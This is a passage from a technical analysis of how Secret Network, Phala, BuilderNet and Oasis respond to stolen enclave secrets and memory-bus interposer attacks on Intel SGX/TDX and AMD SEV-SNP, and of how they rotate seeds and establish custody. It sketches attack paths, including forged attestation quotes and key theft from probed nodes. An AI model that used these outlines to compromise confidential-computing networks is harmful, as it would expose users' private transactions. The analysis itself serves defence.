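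The theft leaves no trace on the chain, because the attacker reads the seed from their own machine's memory and can decrypt their own copy of the ledger at any later time. The researchers told users that there was no way to know whether someone had done this before them. Blockworks quoted them as saying that "all past transactions are compromised". SCRT Labs was estimating how likely it was that someone had taken the seed, while the researchers were advising people on what to assume. The researchers' advice is the better guide for users with something to hide, because a leaked transaction history can't be made private again.

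The researchers extracted the seed from an enclave, so SCRT Labs' claim that no data leaked depends partly on trusting the researchers not to misuse or lose it.

### A new seed from SCRT Labs' server

The November upgrade did not change the seed, so anyone who had already copied it could still read transactions sent after the ejection. SCRT Labs said it was working on seed rotation, so that a compromise would expose only historical data. It had planned rotation for version 1.6 but postponed it to the next upgrade. The seed changed with version 1.7.1 on 1 March 2023, 119 days after the network ejected the vulnerable nodes.

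SCRT Labs could not safely send the new seed the way nodes had received the old one. The seed exchange key is derived from the old seed, so anyone who had stolen that seed could have decrypted the new one from the public chain.

The company instead set up a server, the seed service. When a node started version 1.7.1 and found that it did not have the new seed, it contacted this server. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* describes the exchange:

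1. The node sends the server an attestation report.
2. The server replies with a challenge, a random 4-byte number that it links to the node's public key.
3. The node produces a second attestation report that contains the challenge.
4. The node sends this report to the server, which verifies it and returns the seed.

The challenge rules out old reports, which anyone could otherwise copy because nodes post their evidence on the public chain when they register. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion different challenges, so an old report is very unlikely to contain the right one. The challenge does not stop an attacker with a stolen attestation key that Intel still accepts.

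The change also required SCRT Labs to alter the format of the transaction key, so most developers had to update the library that their applications used to connect to the network. In its release notes, *scrtlabs/SecretNetwork v1.7.1*, the company said that existing programming interfaces would stay the same and that Keplr, a popular wallet, would not need the update.

The rotation also introduced a serious bug. Version 1.7 came with a new encryption scheme that added a salt to every value contracts stored, so that the same value would encrypt differently each time. Part of the salt was a count of the contract calls in the current block. The enclave kept this count in memory and was supposed to reset it for each new block, but it never did. A node that restarted began counting from zero while the others continued from a higher number, so it encrypted the same data differently and could no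 longer agree with them on the state of the chain.

Existing nodes could not restart and new nodes could not join until SCRT Labs fixed the bug, according to an emergency proposal on 2 March (Secret Network, 2023). Voters approved the fix within 24 hours, and SCRT Labs scheduled it for 4 March. In the meantime, operators could not safely restart a node even to install a security update. Changing both the key and the encryption scheme in one rotation carries this kind of risk, and the network had never rehearsed such a rotation on its main chain.

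### Old data stays under the old seed

SCRT Labs planned the rotation in two parts. The first, delivered in version 1.7.1, replaced the seed and changed the encryption scheme. The second would let contracts move their existing data to a new seed, so that the network could rotate again at later upgrades. The documentation still describes this part as "currently in development".

The new scheme prepared for the second part. Contracts store each value under a name, such as an account's address. Under the old scheme, a node needed the unencrypted name to decrypt the value, so it could not simply go through a contract's storage and re-encrypt everything. The new scheme removes this requirement and lets nodes tell which seed protects each value, since they have to read values protected by either one.

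Since March 2023, every new node has received both the original seed and the current one at registration. An attacker who reads such a node's secrets can decrypt everything since launch. The network gained post-compromise security, provided the attacker had not also obtained the new seed, but it still had no forward secrecy.

If the network finished the second part and re-encrypted all current data, it could stop giving the original seed to new nodes that start from a recent snapshot. An attacker who broke into one of these nodes would then be unable to read the old ledger. Someone who already had the original seed could still read it, because copies of the old blocks are public.

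When SCRT Labs changed the seed again in 2025, more than two years after the first rotation, it still had not re-encrypted the data from before March 2023. The original seed could still decrypt that data. In *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.21*, the company called the new change a "lazy" rotation, in which the new seed applies only to contract data written after the upgrade. It said it would return to full re-encryption in future releases.

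### The cost of depending on one company

The seed service let SCRT Labs replace the seed in a single upgrade. A protocol for the nodes to generate a seed together would have taken longer to write and test. Speed mattered because the old seed might already have been stolen, in which case transactions would stay exposed until it was replaced. The new seed was also never sent encrypted with a key that a thief might have.

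The drawback was that the network's privacy depended on one server. Anyone who broke into it, or who could legally force SCRT Labs to hand over the seed, could read everything after the rotation. If the server had failed during the upgrade, nodes could not have fetched the new seed. Secret Network's description covers how the service checks nodes but includes no way for nodes to check what software the service runs.

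SCRT Labs already had much of this power, however. Since the nodes sealed the seed to the company's signature, SCRT Labs could have signed an enclave that prints the seed and run it on its own node. The rotation added no new party that users had to trust, but it did create an easier target. A thief no longer needed to steal the signing key and build a malicious enclave, and only had to reach a machine that was answering requests from the internet. That risk was reasonable for a few days in an emergency, but it would have been a poor permanent arrangement.

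Later versions reduced this dependence. Secret Network's *Seed Server (only for Seed Rotation)* describes the current design, in which an enclave generates the new seed before the upgrade and prints its public keys so that the upgrade script can check that nodes receive the right seed. One party still runs the server during the upgrade and for several days afterwards, and nodes that miss this period have to register again.

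SCRT Labs also planned to stop sealing to its signature in 2025 and to seal to the exact code of the enclave instead. A new version can then receive the old version's secrets only if SCRT Labs signs it and validators with a majority of the voting power approve it. The company therefore lost the ability to take the seed alone but kept a veto over upgrades. However, a faulty enclave could lock the network out of its seed. In that case, validators with at least 66 per cent of the voting power can approve a repaired version by signing a message outside the chain. *Secret Network v 1.18* also requires the signatures of 11 of 25 named validators.

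### A second flaw, without a new seed

Intel disclosed another SGX flaw, Downfall, in August 2023. SCRT Labs froze registrations again and proposed an upgrade that would enforce the fix before Intel did. The network put the proposal to a 24-hour vote, a procedure it had introduced along with seed rotation (Secret Network, 2023). After the upgrade on 14 August, only patched machines could join, and existing nodes had until 21 August to install the fix or move to other hardware. Intel had scheduled its own enforcement for 19 September.

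The network responded much faster than in 2022, but less thoroughly. After the grace period, unpatched machines could not register or restart, but the proposal did not include ejecting those that kept running. It also did not include replacing the seed, although the network had been able to do so since March. SCRT Labs said no further upgrade would be needed to address the vulnerability. An attacker who had used Downfall to copy the seed before the deadline could therefore have kept reading new transactions after every node had installed the patch.

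## Secret Network, Phala and BuilderNet after the memory-bus attacks of 2025

After ÆPIC Leak and Downfall, Secret Network could separate patched machines from unpatched ones, because Intel had issued fixes and attestation quotes showed which machines had them. In the autumn of 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that work just as well on patched machines. In each, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory modules and their slots. The attacks require physical access to the server, but no update from Intel or AMD prevents them.

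### What the researchers took, and at what cost

| Attack | Memory type | Systems that the researchers attacked | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail extended the problem to current machines because it targets DDR5, the newer type of server memory. Battering RAM, by researchers from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, extracted sensitive data from protected servers, and KU Leuven reports that limited access to the motherboard was enough. According to The Hacker News (2025), the interposer also let the researchers corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

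A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap and used it to steal an SGX attestation key, which signs quotes, from a machine in fully trusted status. Intel's verification library accepted the quotes they forged with it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from the same universities and Synkhronix describe extracting the key that an Intel enclave uses to certify attestation keys. They needed to observe only one signing operation, on a machine whose status was UpToDate. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for enclaves that did not exist.

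Earlier published estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) puts it at three minutes for TEE.fail. Any of these times would fit into a maintenance visit. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, which a machine's operator already does.

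On AMD, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, but they do not report taking the chip's own attestation key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's SGX and TDX keep attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. An attacker with an interposer on an Intel server can therefore create fake group members, whereas the AMD result shows only that an attacker can steal keys from a genuine member.

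A forged quote works against anyone who relies on the quote alone. The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as UpToDate. It also passed Automata's verification contract on a test network. Automata's contracts check quotes for applications on 11 blockchains. A verifier that compared the measurements with a list of approved software would have rejected this quote, but a forger can copy the approved measurements too.

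NVIDIA's confidential GPUs did not remove this weakness. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the GPU workload without any protection.

### Why there was no recovery to wait for

Intel and AMD both declined to treat the attacks as flaws in their products. After WireTap, Intel said its memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, The Hacker News reported. Intel planned no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and advised customers to keep servers in secure places or use cloud providers that do. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the DDR5 work did not change this position. AMD published *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) on the same day, 28 October, and announced no planned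 mitigations. In July 2026, Sardar (2026) still listed WireTap and TEE.fail without a CVE.

The vendors' position is consistent, since they had excluded such attacks before anyone carried them out. But it is of little use to a network that admits any machine with a valid quote, because the people who run the machines can open the case. Chuang and colleagues describe a gap between the threat model of server TEEs, which relies on the operator for physical security, and applications that use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

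Intel could not have fixed the problem with an ordinary update. According to Chuang and colleagues, the company indicated that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine. Verifiers would therefore have no higher patch level to require, and they would get the same status from a probed server as from an untouched one.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 systems, so for a few weeks an operator might have tried to sort machines by processor generation. After TEE.fail broke DDR5 systems too, groups had to judge members by facts that an attestation quote does not contain, such as who runs a machine and where it is located.

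### Secret Network: a closed list and a new seed

Secret Network acted before the public disclosure. The WireTap researchers had used a forged quote to join its test network, where they received the consensus seed, the secret from which every node derives its keys. By the time the attack became public on 30 September 2025, the main network was already running version 1.22, in which Secret Network had made three changes:

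- it stopped accepting new nodes;
- it created an allowlist of known nodes, including its validators and the servers that answer applications' queries;
- it replaced the seed, in case someone else had found the same technique.

The researchers told the network that they had taken nothing from its main chain. Replacing the seed was still sensible, because anyone could have joined with a forged quote before the freeze. In 2022 the network had changed the seed 119 days after ejecting vulnerable nodes, and after Downfall it had not changed it at all. This time it put all three measures into one upgrade.

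The measures depend on each other. Freezing admission would not have affected a fake node that had already joined, and that node would have received the new seed if the network had sent it to every existing member. The allowlist can prevent this if the network sends the new seed only to listed nodes. As in 2023, the new seed did not protect data already on the chain.

An allowlist defends well against forged newcomers, but it does not stop an operator on the list from attaching a probe to a genuine node. TEE.fail included such an attack on Secret Network. Chuang and colleagues could have forged a quote with a certification key they had already stolen, but instead they probed a node and extracted the private key its enclave uses to exchange secrets. When a node registers, the chain publishes a copy of the seed encrypted for that node, so this private key is enough to decrypt it. The attack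 gave them what they call the network's master key without targeting Intel's attestation enclaves.

Chuang and colleagues do not state whether the node belonged to the test network or the main one. Secret Network's assurances about the test network concerned WireTap, so they do not settle the question for TEE.fail. The method would be the same on either network. To use it on the main network, an attacker needs control of one listed node.

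On the day of the TEE.fail disclosure, Secret Network told users and node operators that they did not need to do anything, because it had already dealt with WireTap, which the new attack extended to more processors. Its response to WireTap addresses forged quotes but not theft from a genuine node. The company also argued that nobody could solder wires to a machine in a certified data centre, but it was referring to SecretVM and SecretAI, which it runs on its own servers. Other people run the validators, and the description of the allowlist does not require their machines to be in a data centre.

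The list therefore replaced trust in the hardware with trust in each listed operator. That may be reasonable for validators that are publicly known and have income to lose. But an operator can read the seed without leaving a trace on the chain, so the risk to its reputation is a deterrent only if it expects to be discovered some other way.

One of the network's longer-term ideas has the same problem. The network said it was looking for ways to harden the two Intel enclaves that produce and certify quotes. If that worked, forgery would be harder, but an attacker could still steal the node's key directly. Chuang and colleagues included that attack to show that protecting Intel's enclaves is not enough.

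For version 1.23, the network planned to require a governance vote to admit new nodes, except those on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Azure rule was in force by the time of the 2026 review. It reopens admission with some protection against physical attacks, because an attacker at home cannot attach a probe to a server in Microsoft's data center. The nodes already on the list that run elsewhere are now easier targets, and they all hold the same seed.

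### Phala: from SGX to TDX

Phala runs a network of machines that execute other people's programs in enclaves. Phala (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that it would admit no new SGX workers, shut down all existing ones and move to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. It described TDX as built for DDR5, outside the scope of WireTap, and "hardened against physical bus-level attacks".

Twenty-eight days later, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail. They forged TDX quotes and broke the protection of applications that rely on dstack, Phala's open-source kit for running containers in TDX virtual machines. They demonstrated this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both of which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without a TEE.

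Phala was right that WireTap did not cover TDX, but wrong about the hardening. TDX and server SGX both encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel had moved to this design to protect up to a terabyte of memory, while the older SGX for desktop chips protected at most 512 megabytes. In September, it was more useful to ask whether TDX shared the weakness that WireTap exploited than whether anyone had yet attacked TDX.

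Phala's eviction was more thorough than Secret Network's because it removed the whole affected class of machine. It was also costly for people who had bought SGX hardware to earn money on the network. But removing the machines did not remove any secrets that their operators might already have copied. Although Phala's account lists the theft of encryption keys from enclaves among the consequences of WireTap, its plan does not include replacing the keys that SGX workers had used.

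Phala argued that its master key was safe because a permissioned set of gatekeepers holds it and no new gatekeeper had joined since deployment. This rules out a gatekeeper that entered with a forged quote. As with Secret Network's list, and for the same reason, it is weaker evidence against a dishonest operator among the original gatekeepers. Phala also reported no evidence of compromise, but a passive probe on the memory bus would probably not leave any in the network's records.

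Later in 2025, Phala joined an effort to prove where TEE machines are located, which addresses the weakness TDX and SGX share.

### BuilderNet: no change

BuilderNet, a project of the research company Flashbots, is a network of machines that assemble Ethereum blocks. Its operators see valuable information about pending trades, and TDX is supposed to keep them from using it. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator with a probe could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

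Flashbots replied that the attacks "do not deviate from the current threat model" and required no changes on its part. The researchers had attacked a lab instance, not a production one. Flashbots admits only approved operators to production and requires them to run their nodes in approved clouds, where they cannot touch the hardware. BuilderNet also checks each node's IP address against a list. Flashbots acknowledged that the researchers described forging quotes from Azure's virtual security chip, but said a forged quote alone does not get past the address check.

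Flashbots' response is the most defensible of the three with regard to outsiders. It had introduced the cloud requirement before the attacks, so a stranger with a second-hand server could not have joined by forging a quote. Since Flashbots had never relied on the property that failed to exclude such strangers, the disclosure did not oblige it to act against them.

The reply is less convincing about approved operators. Suppose an operator rents an ordinary virtual machine in an approved cloud to get an approved address. The operator then steals a key from a server at home, forges a quote with BuilderNet's approved measurements, and sends it through the rented machine. Both the attestation check and the address check succeed, and the secrets end up outside any enclave. Whether this would work in practice depends on how BuilderNet ties an address to a particular machine, which Flashbots did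 not explain. If forged Azure quotes can pass the attestation check, Azure's signature does not tie the address to a machine.

By its own account, BuilderNet also did not need to rotate anything, because no attacker had reached a production machine. Flashbots accepts that this conclusion depends on the cloud providers' physical security. It is helping to design a system that would admit any machine provably hosted in an approved data centre. In the long term, it aims to replace reliance on trusted infrastructure with cryptographic verification.

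The three projects ended up in similar positions. According to the 2026 review, every network that published a response either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

### Evidence of who controls a machine

Evidence of custody, meaning a signed statement about who physically controls a machine, would have stopped the cheapest version of these attacks. In that version, an attacker buys a used server, steals its certification key at home, and forges quotes for any group that will accept them. Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to that server, so every forged quote carries the server's identity. If a verifier also requires a trusted organisation to vouch for that identity, the attacker has to get a probe into a machine that the organisation guards.

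Sakurai points out that the statement and the quote must refer to the same physical machine. Otherwise an attacker could present a genuine quote from a server at home with a cloud provider's published certificate for a different server.

Large cloud providers differ in whether they certify that a virtual machine runs in their cloud. On Azure, a certificate chain ending at Microsoft shows this. But customers must also trust Microsoft's software, because the hardware quote measures a Microsoft layer beneath the customer's system, and customers cannot match the running layer to its published source code. According to the 2026 review, Google signed no statement that its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines ran in its cloud, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own machine and obtain a quote that looked the same as one from a Google data centre.

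Secret Network had named Google, along with Azure and IBM, as a provider whose attestation guarantees a secure location. The two accounts are compatible if Secret Network meant Google's managed service Confidential Space, which issues tokens signed by Google but runs only containers. AMD has its own mechanism, in which a chip signs quotes with a key that AMD derives for a registered cloud provider. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as reserving the mechanism for such providers.

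Secret Network, Phala, Near, Oasis and Nillion launched the Proof of Cloud alliance in October 2025. Its members check each other's servers and register which chip is in which facility. At the first level, human witnesses inspect each processor. The second would use the design by Rezabek and colleagues, in which the enclave's quote authenticates a key in the host's TPM (a security chip or its virtual equivalent), and the cloud provider's certificate for the TPM shows whose machine it is. The third would add continuous monitoring. At the time of the 2026 review, only the first level was operating, and outsiders could not yet query the public register.

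The main advantage of this approach is that witnesses can vouch for servers whose hosting company will not sign anything. Inspecting every processor by hand scales poorly, and additions to the register require a majority vote.

**Platform Ownership Endorsements.** Intel's proposal, POE for short, has the owner of a server sign for it:

1. The owner reads the server's Platform Instance ID, which appears in Intel's certificate for the machine.
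2. The owner, or a company acting for it, signs a statement that contains this identifier, the owner's name, and a start and end date.
3. The verifier checks a quote in the usual way and then compares the identifier in Intel's certificate with the one in the statement.
4. If they match, the relying party learns the owner's name and decides whether to trust that owner.

Any hosting company could do this, so a small provider would be on the same footing as the large clouds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) revises the format of the statements. It was published as an IETF draft in July 2026 and expires in January 2027. The first version of Intel's generator, announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel), extracts the identifiers but does not yet produce signed statements. In September 2026, Sakurai described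 Intel as shipping POE with its attestation software. Owners still have to deliver the statements separately from the quotes, although Intel has described a later version that would put them inside the quotes.

POE covers only SGX and TDX. Sakurai's own system, TEE Anchor, extends the same idea to AMD and Arm chips. An organisation issues ordinary certificates for the chip identifiers of its machines and can revoke them without waiting for the chip vendor. In tests on TDX and SGX, the extra check added about five milliseconds to verification. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

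### What custody evidence leaves open

POE establishes a claim of ownership, and owners can sign for servers they keep at home. The draft leaves relying parties to decide whose signatures to accept, so a network that adopts POE still keeps an allowlist, but of organisations instead of machines. This list is easier to maintain. A hosting company also has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous node operator, but the company has to watch over many more machines.

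A POE can also remain valid after the server changes hands. Bronk and colleagues define no way to revoke an individual POE. They recommend short validity periods, but the default in Intel's generator is five years. If a hosting company signs a POE for a server in June 2026 and sells the server in 2028 without resetting it, the buyer can attach a probe, steal the key and present forged quotes with the company's POE until June 2031.

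Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a server changes hands, because the reset creates a new identifier that no old statement matches. This protects against a buyer who starts work after the reset, but not against someone who stole the key beforehand, since the old statement still matches the thief's quotes. To block the thief, verifiers have to stop accepting the old statement, the old Intel certificate or both. The company that signed the statement could revoke its signing certificate, but this would also invalidate every other statement signed with it. Bronk and colleagues suggest using separate signing certificates for separate batches of machines, so that revoking one invalidates fewer statements.

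The draft also suggests refreshing the statements at each TCB recovery, which works as a routine schedule. But memory-bus attacks do not lead to a recovery, so a group that learns of a theft cannot wait for the next recovery to refresh them.

Custody evidence also moves trust to the data centre's staff and to the governments that can compel its owner. According to the 2026 review, a probe in a large data centre is hard to hide, since someone has to get the equipment past guards, install it on a running machine and retrieve the data. A secret legal order is easier to hide. Spreading members over several countries does not solve this if they all hold the same secret, because compromising one site exposes it.

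*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the seed of the attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. An attacker can therefore impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre without entering the building.

Evidence of custody also does not help with secrets that a group has already given out. A statement signed today shows who owns a machine now, but not whether a previous owner, or the current one before joining the scheme, copied the group secret. A network that starts to require custody evidence should first evict the members that cannot provide it and then replace the secret.

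## Oasis: new key-manager secrets at fixed intervals

Secret Network replaced its seed only after researchers showed they could steal it. Oasis, another blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX enclaves, can replace its secrets at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone has found a flaw. It also keeps its most valuable secrets on far fewer machines than Secret Network does.

### Key managers and the nodes that run contracts

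Oasis runs several parallel chains, called ParaTimes, on one shared set of validators. Two of them, Sapphire and Cipher, are confidential. Their compute nodes run contracts inside enclaves and encrypt what the contracts store. The keys come from the key manager, a separate enclave program that only a few nodes run. At the end of November 2023, the main network had 5 key-manager nodes, 24 compute nodes for Sapphire and 33 for Cipher (Oasis 2023). On 28 February 2025, the numbers were 6, 34 and 41 (Oasis 2025).

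Every key manager holds the master secrets, from which it derives the keys for each ParaTime. When a compute node needs a key, its enclave asks a key manager. Oasis' *Key Manager* describes the signed policy that governs these requests. The policy lists enclaves by identity, meaning the hash of an enclave's code together with its signer's key, and it grants two kinds of permission:

- Some compute enclaves may request a ParaTime's private keys.
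- Some key-manager enclaves may copy the master secrets from an existing key manager. A new version of the program needs this permission during an upgrade, while key managers that run identical code may always copy from each other.

Key managers accept a new policy only if enough authorised people have signed it. The enclave's code contains the signers' public keys and the number of signatures required, so a node's operator cannot change either.

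An attacker who breaks into a compute node therefore does not get the master secrets, whereas on Secret Network breaking into any node could expose the seed. Suppose again that each machine independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that a secret leaks within the year is then about 45 per cent if sixty machines hold it and about 5 per cent if five do.

Compute nodes are still worth attacking. According to a code comment reproduced on pkg.go.dev, the policy controls access by ParaTime, not by individual contract. A compromised Sapphire enclave could therefore request the keys of any Sapphire contract, though not Cipher's keys. It would get no new keys after the network evicted it.

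Key managers seal their secrets to the exact code of the enclave and to one processor. A new version cannot open the old version's file, so the operator deletes the file and the upgraded node copies the secrets from its peers. Oasis' *Upgrading Key Managers* tells operators with several nodes to keep about half of them on the old version until the others have finished copying. Sealing to the exact code avoids the weakness Secret Network had in 2022, when any enclave signed by SCRT Labs could open a node's sealed seed. But it also means that the secrets survive only if some key managers stay up, and that every machine that joins receives whatever secrets the others hold.

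### Ephemeral secrets: one for each epoch

Oasis uses two kinds of secret because it protects two kinds of data. Nodes need to decrypt a transaction only once, shortly after a user sends it, but they may need to read a contract's stored data (its state) for years.

Transactions get an ephemeral secret that lasts for one epoch, the network's basic period for committee changes, which is about an hour. Oasis published the design, Oasis' *ADR 0021* (2022), on 1 December 2022, two days after SCRT Labs disclosed the theft of Secret Network's seed. (An ADR, or architectural decision record, is the format in which the project's developers propose changes.) The secret for the next epoch reaches the committee of key managers like this:

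1. Each key-manager enclave has its own key pair for encryption, and its node registers the public key on the chain.
2. At a random moment in the epoch, each key manager checks whether another one has already published a secret for the next epoch. If not, its enclave generates one at random.
3. The enclave looks up the current committee on the chain, encrypts the secret separately to each member's public key and signs the result.
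4. The node publishes the encrypted copies in a transaction. The network accepts the first such transaction for an epoch and discards any others.
5. Each member's enclave confirms that the secret appeared on the chain and decrypts its own copy. A member without a copy asks the members that have one.

Enclaves keep ephemeral secrets in memory and never seal them to disk. According to Oasis' *Eden Upgrade*, they discard old ones after a few epochs, and the signed policy includes a maximum age. This deletion provides forward secrecy: an attacker who reads a key manager's memory today gets the current secret and the few before it, but not last month's. Once a secret is deleted, nobody can decrypt the transactions that relied on it, including their senders, unless a sender kept extra data.

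Ephemeral secrets also provide post-compromise security. Each one is random, so old secrets do not help an attacker compute the next. After an eviction, the key managers stop encrypting new secrets to the evicted enclave, which loses access to new transactions within about an epoch.

Oasis acknowledges two weaknesses in the design. If enough key managers restart at the wrong moment, they lose the epoch's secret and the network has to wait for the next one. Forward secrecy also protects only earlier epochs, so an attacker who gets in at the end of an hour-long epoch can read transactions from its beginning.

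The enclaves' encryption keys are a further weakness, because the encrypted copies of every ephemeral secret stay in the chain's public history. Anyone who steals an enclave's private key can decrypt every copy encrypted to that key. The TEE.fail researchers took Secret Network's master key this way. Oasis claims that an attacker who compromises an enclave cannot recover secrets from earlier epochs, but that is true only if the enclave has replaced its encryption key and deleted the old one. *ADR 0021* sets no schedule for replacing these keys. If an enclave used one key for thirty days, someone who stole it could decrypt about 720 ephemeral secrets.

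### Master secrets: numbered generations

The keys for contract state come from master secrets. Until 2023, Oasis had no way to replace the master secret. Oasis' *ADR 0022* (2023) proposed a series of master secrets, numbered from generation 0, with a rotation interval that the policy sets in epochs. An interval of zero turns off rotation after the first generation.

Losing an ephemeral secret costs the network an hour, but losing a master secret would make contract state unreadable for good. The procedure is correspondingly more careful:

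1. Once the interval has run out, a key-manager enclave generates a random secret and encrypts it to the members of the committee. The network rejects the proposal unless it covers a majority of them, comes from a committee member and has the next number in the series.
2. Each member's enclave decrypts the secret, checks it, seals it to disk and announces a checksum that shows which secret it holds.
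3. At the next epoch, the network counts the announcements. If a majority of members have stored the secret, the new generation takes effect. If not, a key manager can make another proposal in the following epoch.
4. The enclaves check the network's decision and begin to use the new generation.

In a committee of five, three members must therefore have the secret on disk before anyone encrypts data under it. The other two can copy it from them.

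The checksums form a hash chain. Each one is a keyed hash (KMAC) of the generation's secret and the previous checksum:

checksum₀ = KMAC(secret₀, ParaTime identifier)

checksumₙ = KMAC(secretₙ, checksumₙ₋₁)

The chain publishes only the latest checksum, so a new key manager has to verify the secrets backwards from the newest. If the latest generation is 2, it asks a peer for secret₂ and checksum₁, hashes them together and compares the result with the published checksum₂. If they match, both secret₂ and checksum₁ are genuine, and it can use checksum₁ to check secret₁ in the same way, and so on down to generation 0. This prevents a new key manager from accepting a false secret from a faulty or dishonest peer, but it doesn't restrict who can obtain the real secrets.

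*ADR 0022* is titled "Forward-Secret Master Secrets", but the design does not provide forward secrecy. A joining enclave copies every past generation of secrets because nodes need the old keys to read old state, so anyone who compromises the newest member also gets the secrets from before it joined. Oasis conceded in *ADR 0023* (2025) that compromising a single key-manager enclave would reveal past secrets and might expose the state of the ParaTimes that rely on them. The benefit *ADR 0022* lists is post-compromise security, since an enclave that has left cannot reveal secrets the committee generates afterwards.

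To see how the two kinds of secret differ, suppose that the network rotates its master secret daily, and that enclaves keep ephemeral secrets for three hours and often replace their own encryption keys. An attacker starts reading one key manager's memory at noon on 10 March, and the network evicts that machine at noon on 12 March.

| Data | Can the attacker read it? | Property that covers this data |
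|---|---|---|
| Transactions before about 9:00 on 10 March | No | Forward secrecy |
| Transactions from then until about 13:00 on 12 March | Yes | Neither |
| Later transactions | No | Post-compromise security |
| State from before the attack | Yes | Forward secrecy, which master secrets lack |
| State from 10 March until the first generation that the evicted machine did not receive | Yes | Neither |
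| Later state | No | Post-compromise security |

The protection in the first row is limited because a transaction usually changes a contract's state. An attacker who cannot read a payment from February may still be able to read the balances before and after it.

To protect old state, a ParaTime has to re-encrypt it under a newer generation. *ADR 0022* makes this possible but leaves it to each ParaTime. Re-encryption would not protect copies of the old state that someone already has. The old master secrets would also stay in circulation, because the design has no step for retiring a generation, so new members would keep copying secrets that nobody needed. The hash chain would allow the committee to drop them. A new member checks the secrets from newest to oldest, so it could stop at the oldest generation still in use without weakening the check on the rest.

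### How often a network can afford to rotate

Frequent rotation makes joining slower because every new member copies the whole series. *ADR 0022* gives the copying times that Oasis measured on a single machine, without network delay. The two right-hand columns show how long a network would take to accumulate that many secrets.

| Master secrets | Time to copy them | At one a day | At one an hour |
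|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 s | 10 days | 10 hours |
| 100 | 52 s | 3 months | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 2 min 45 s | 2.7 years | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 21 min 17 s | 27 years | 14 months |

The figures fit a fixed time of about 40 seconds plus an eighth of a second for each secret. A network that rotated daily for ten years would have about 3,650 secrets, and a new key manager would copy them in about eight minutes. With hourly rotation, it would have nearly 88,000. If the trend held that far beyond the largest test, copying them would take about three hours, and longer over a real network.

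A node has to copy everything only when it first joins and at every upgrade of the key-manager program. It seals what it has copied, so after an interruption it resumes where it left off. During an upgrade, up to half of the committee may be copying at once. Even so, daily rotation adds little overhead, and hourly rotation would be manageable for a year or two.

The stronger argument against hourly rotation is that it adds little over daily rotation. A shorter interval reduces only the time between an eviction and the next new secret. Secret Network took 119 days over that step in 2022 and 2023. A daily timetable would have cut it to about one day, and an hourly one would have saved at most another 23 hours. Neither would have helped during the 85 days before the eviction, because the vulnerable members would have received each new secret too.

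A network with scheduled rotation also needs a way to rotate in an emergency. On Oasis, the people who sign the policy can shorten the interval, after which a key manager can propose a new secret. The network then takes until the next epoch to accept it, and the enclaves have to confirm it before anyone can derive keys from it. This should take an hour or two once the signatures are in place. Unlike Secret Network in 2023, Oasis would be using a mechanism it had already run many times.

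### From proposal to main network

*ADR 0022* still has the status "Proposed", while *ADR 0021* is "Accepted". The "Proposed" label is out of date, because Oasis built and released both designs. In October 2023 it upgraded its test network with a key manager that supported master-key rotation (Oasis, 2023). The main network followed on 29 November 2023 with an upgrade called Eden, and a matching key manager came out the next day. In its announcement, Oasis listed rotation of both ephemeral and state keys among the changes, to limit the damage from compromised key managers.

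It is less clear how often the main network rotates its master secret. The notes for the Eden upgrade say that ParaTimes "can now rotate state keys daily", which describes what the software allows, but they do not give the interval set in the policy. If a policy has no interval, the software treats it as zero, which means no rotation. The example test-network policy in Oasis' *Signing Key Manager Policy* has no interval, but it may predate the feature. Anyone who runs a node can check whether rotation is happening, because the key manager's public status includes the current generation and the epoch of the last rotation.

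Rotation by the key managers also achieves nothing unless the ParaTimes use the new generations. Each request for a long-term key contains a generation number, so a ParaTime that kept requesting generation 0 would keep writing state under the oldest secret. Determining what Oasis' master secrets protect in practice would require checking both the rotation interval and the generation under which Sapphire and Cipher write.

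The Eden upgrade showed a risk of keeping keys in enclaves that trust only the chain. Eden restarted the network from a new first block, but the key managers rejected it because too few of the old network's validators had signed it. Without keys, the confidential ParaTimes could not run. Engineers and validators collected more signatures and issued them in a new software release while the upgrade was still under way. Oasis called the check too strict, but the key managers needed some check of this kind. An enclave reads the committee's membership from the chain, so an operator who could give it a fake chain could make it encrypt the next secret to the operator's own keys.

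### Oasis in 2022 and 2025

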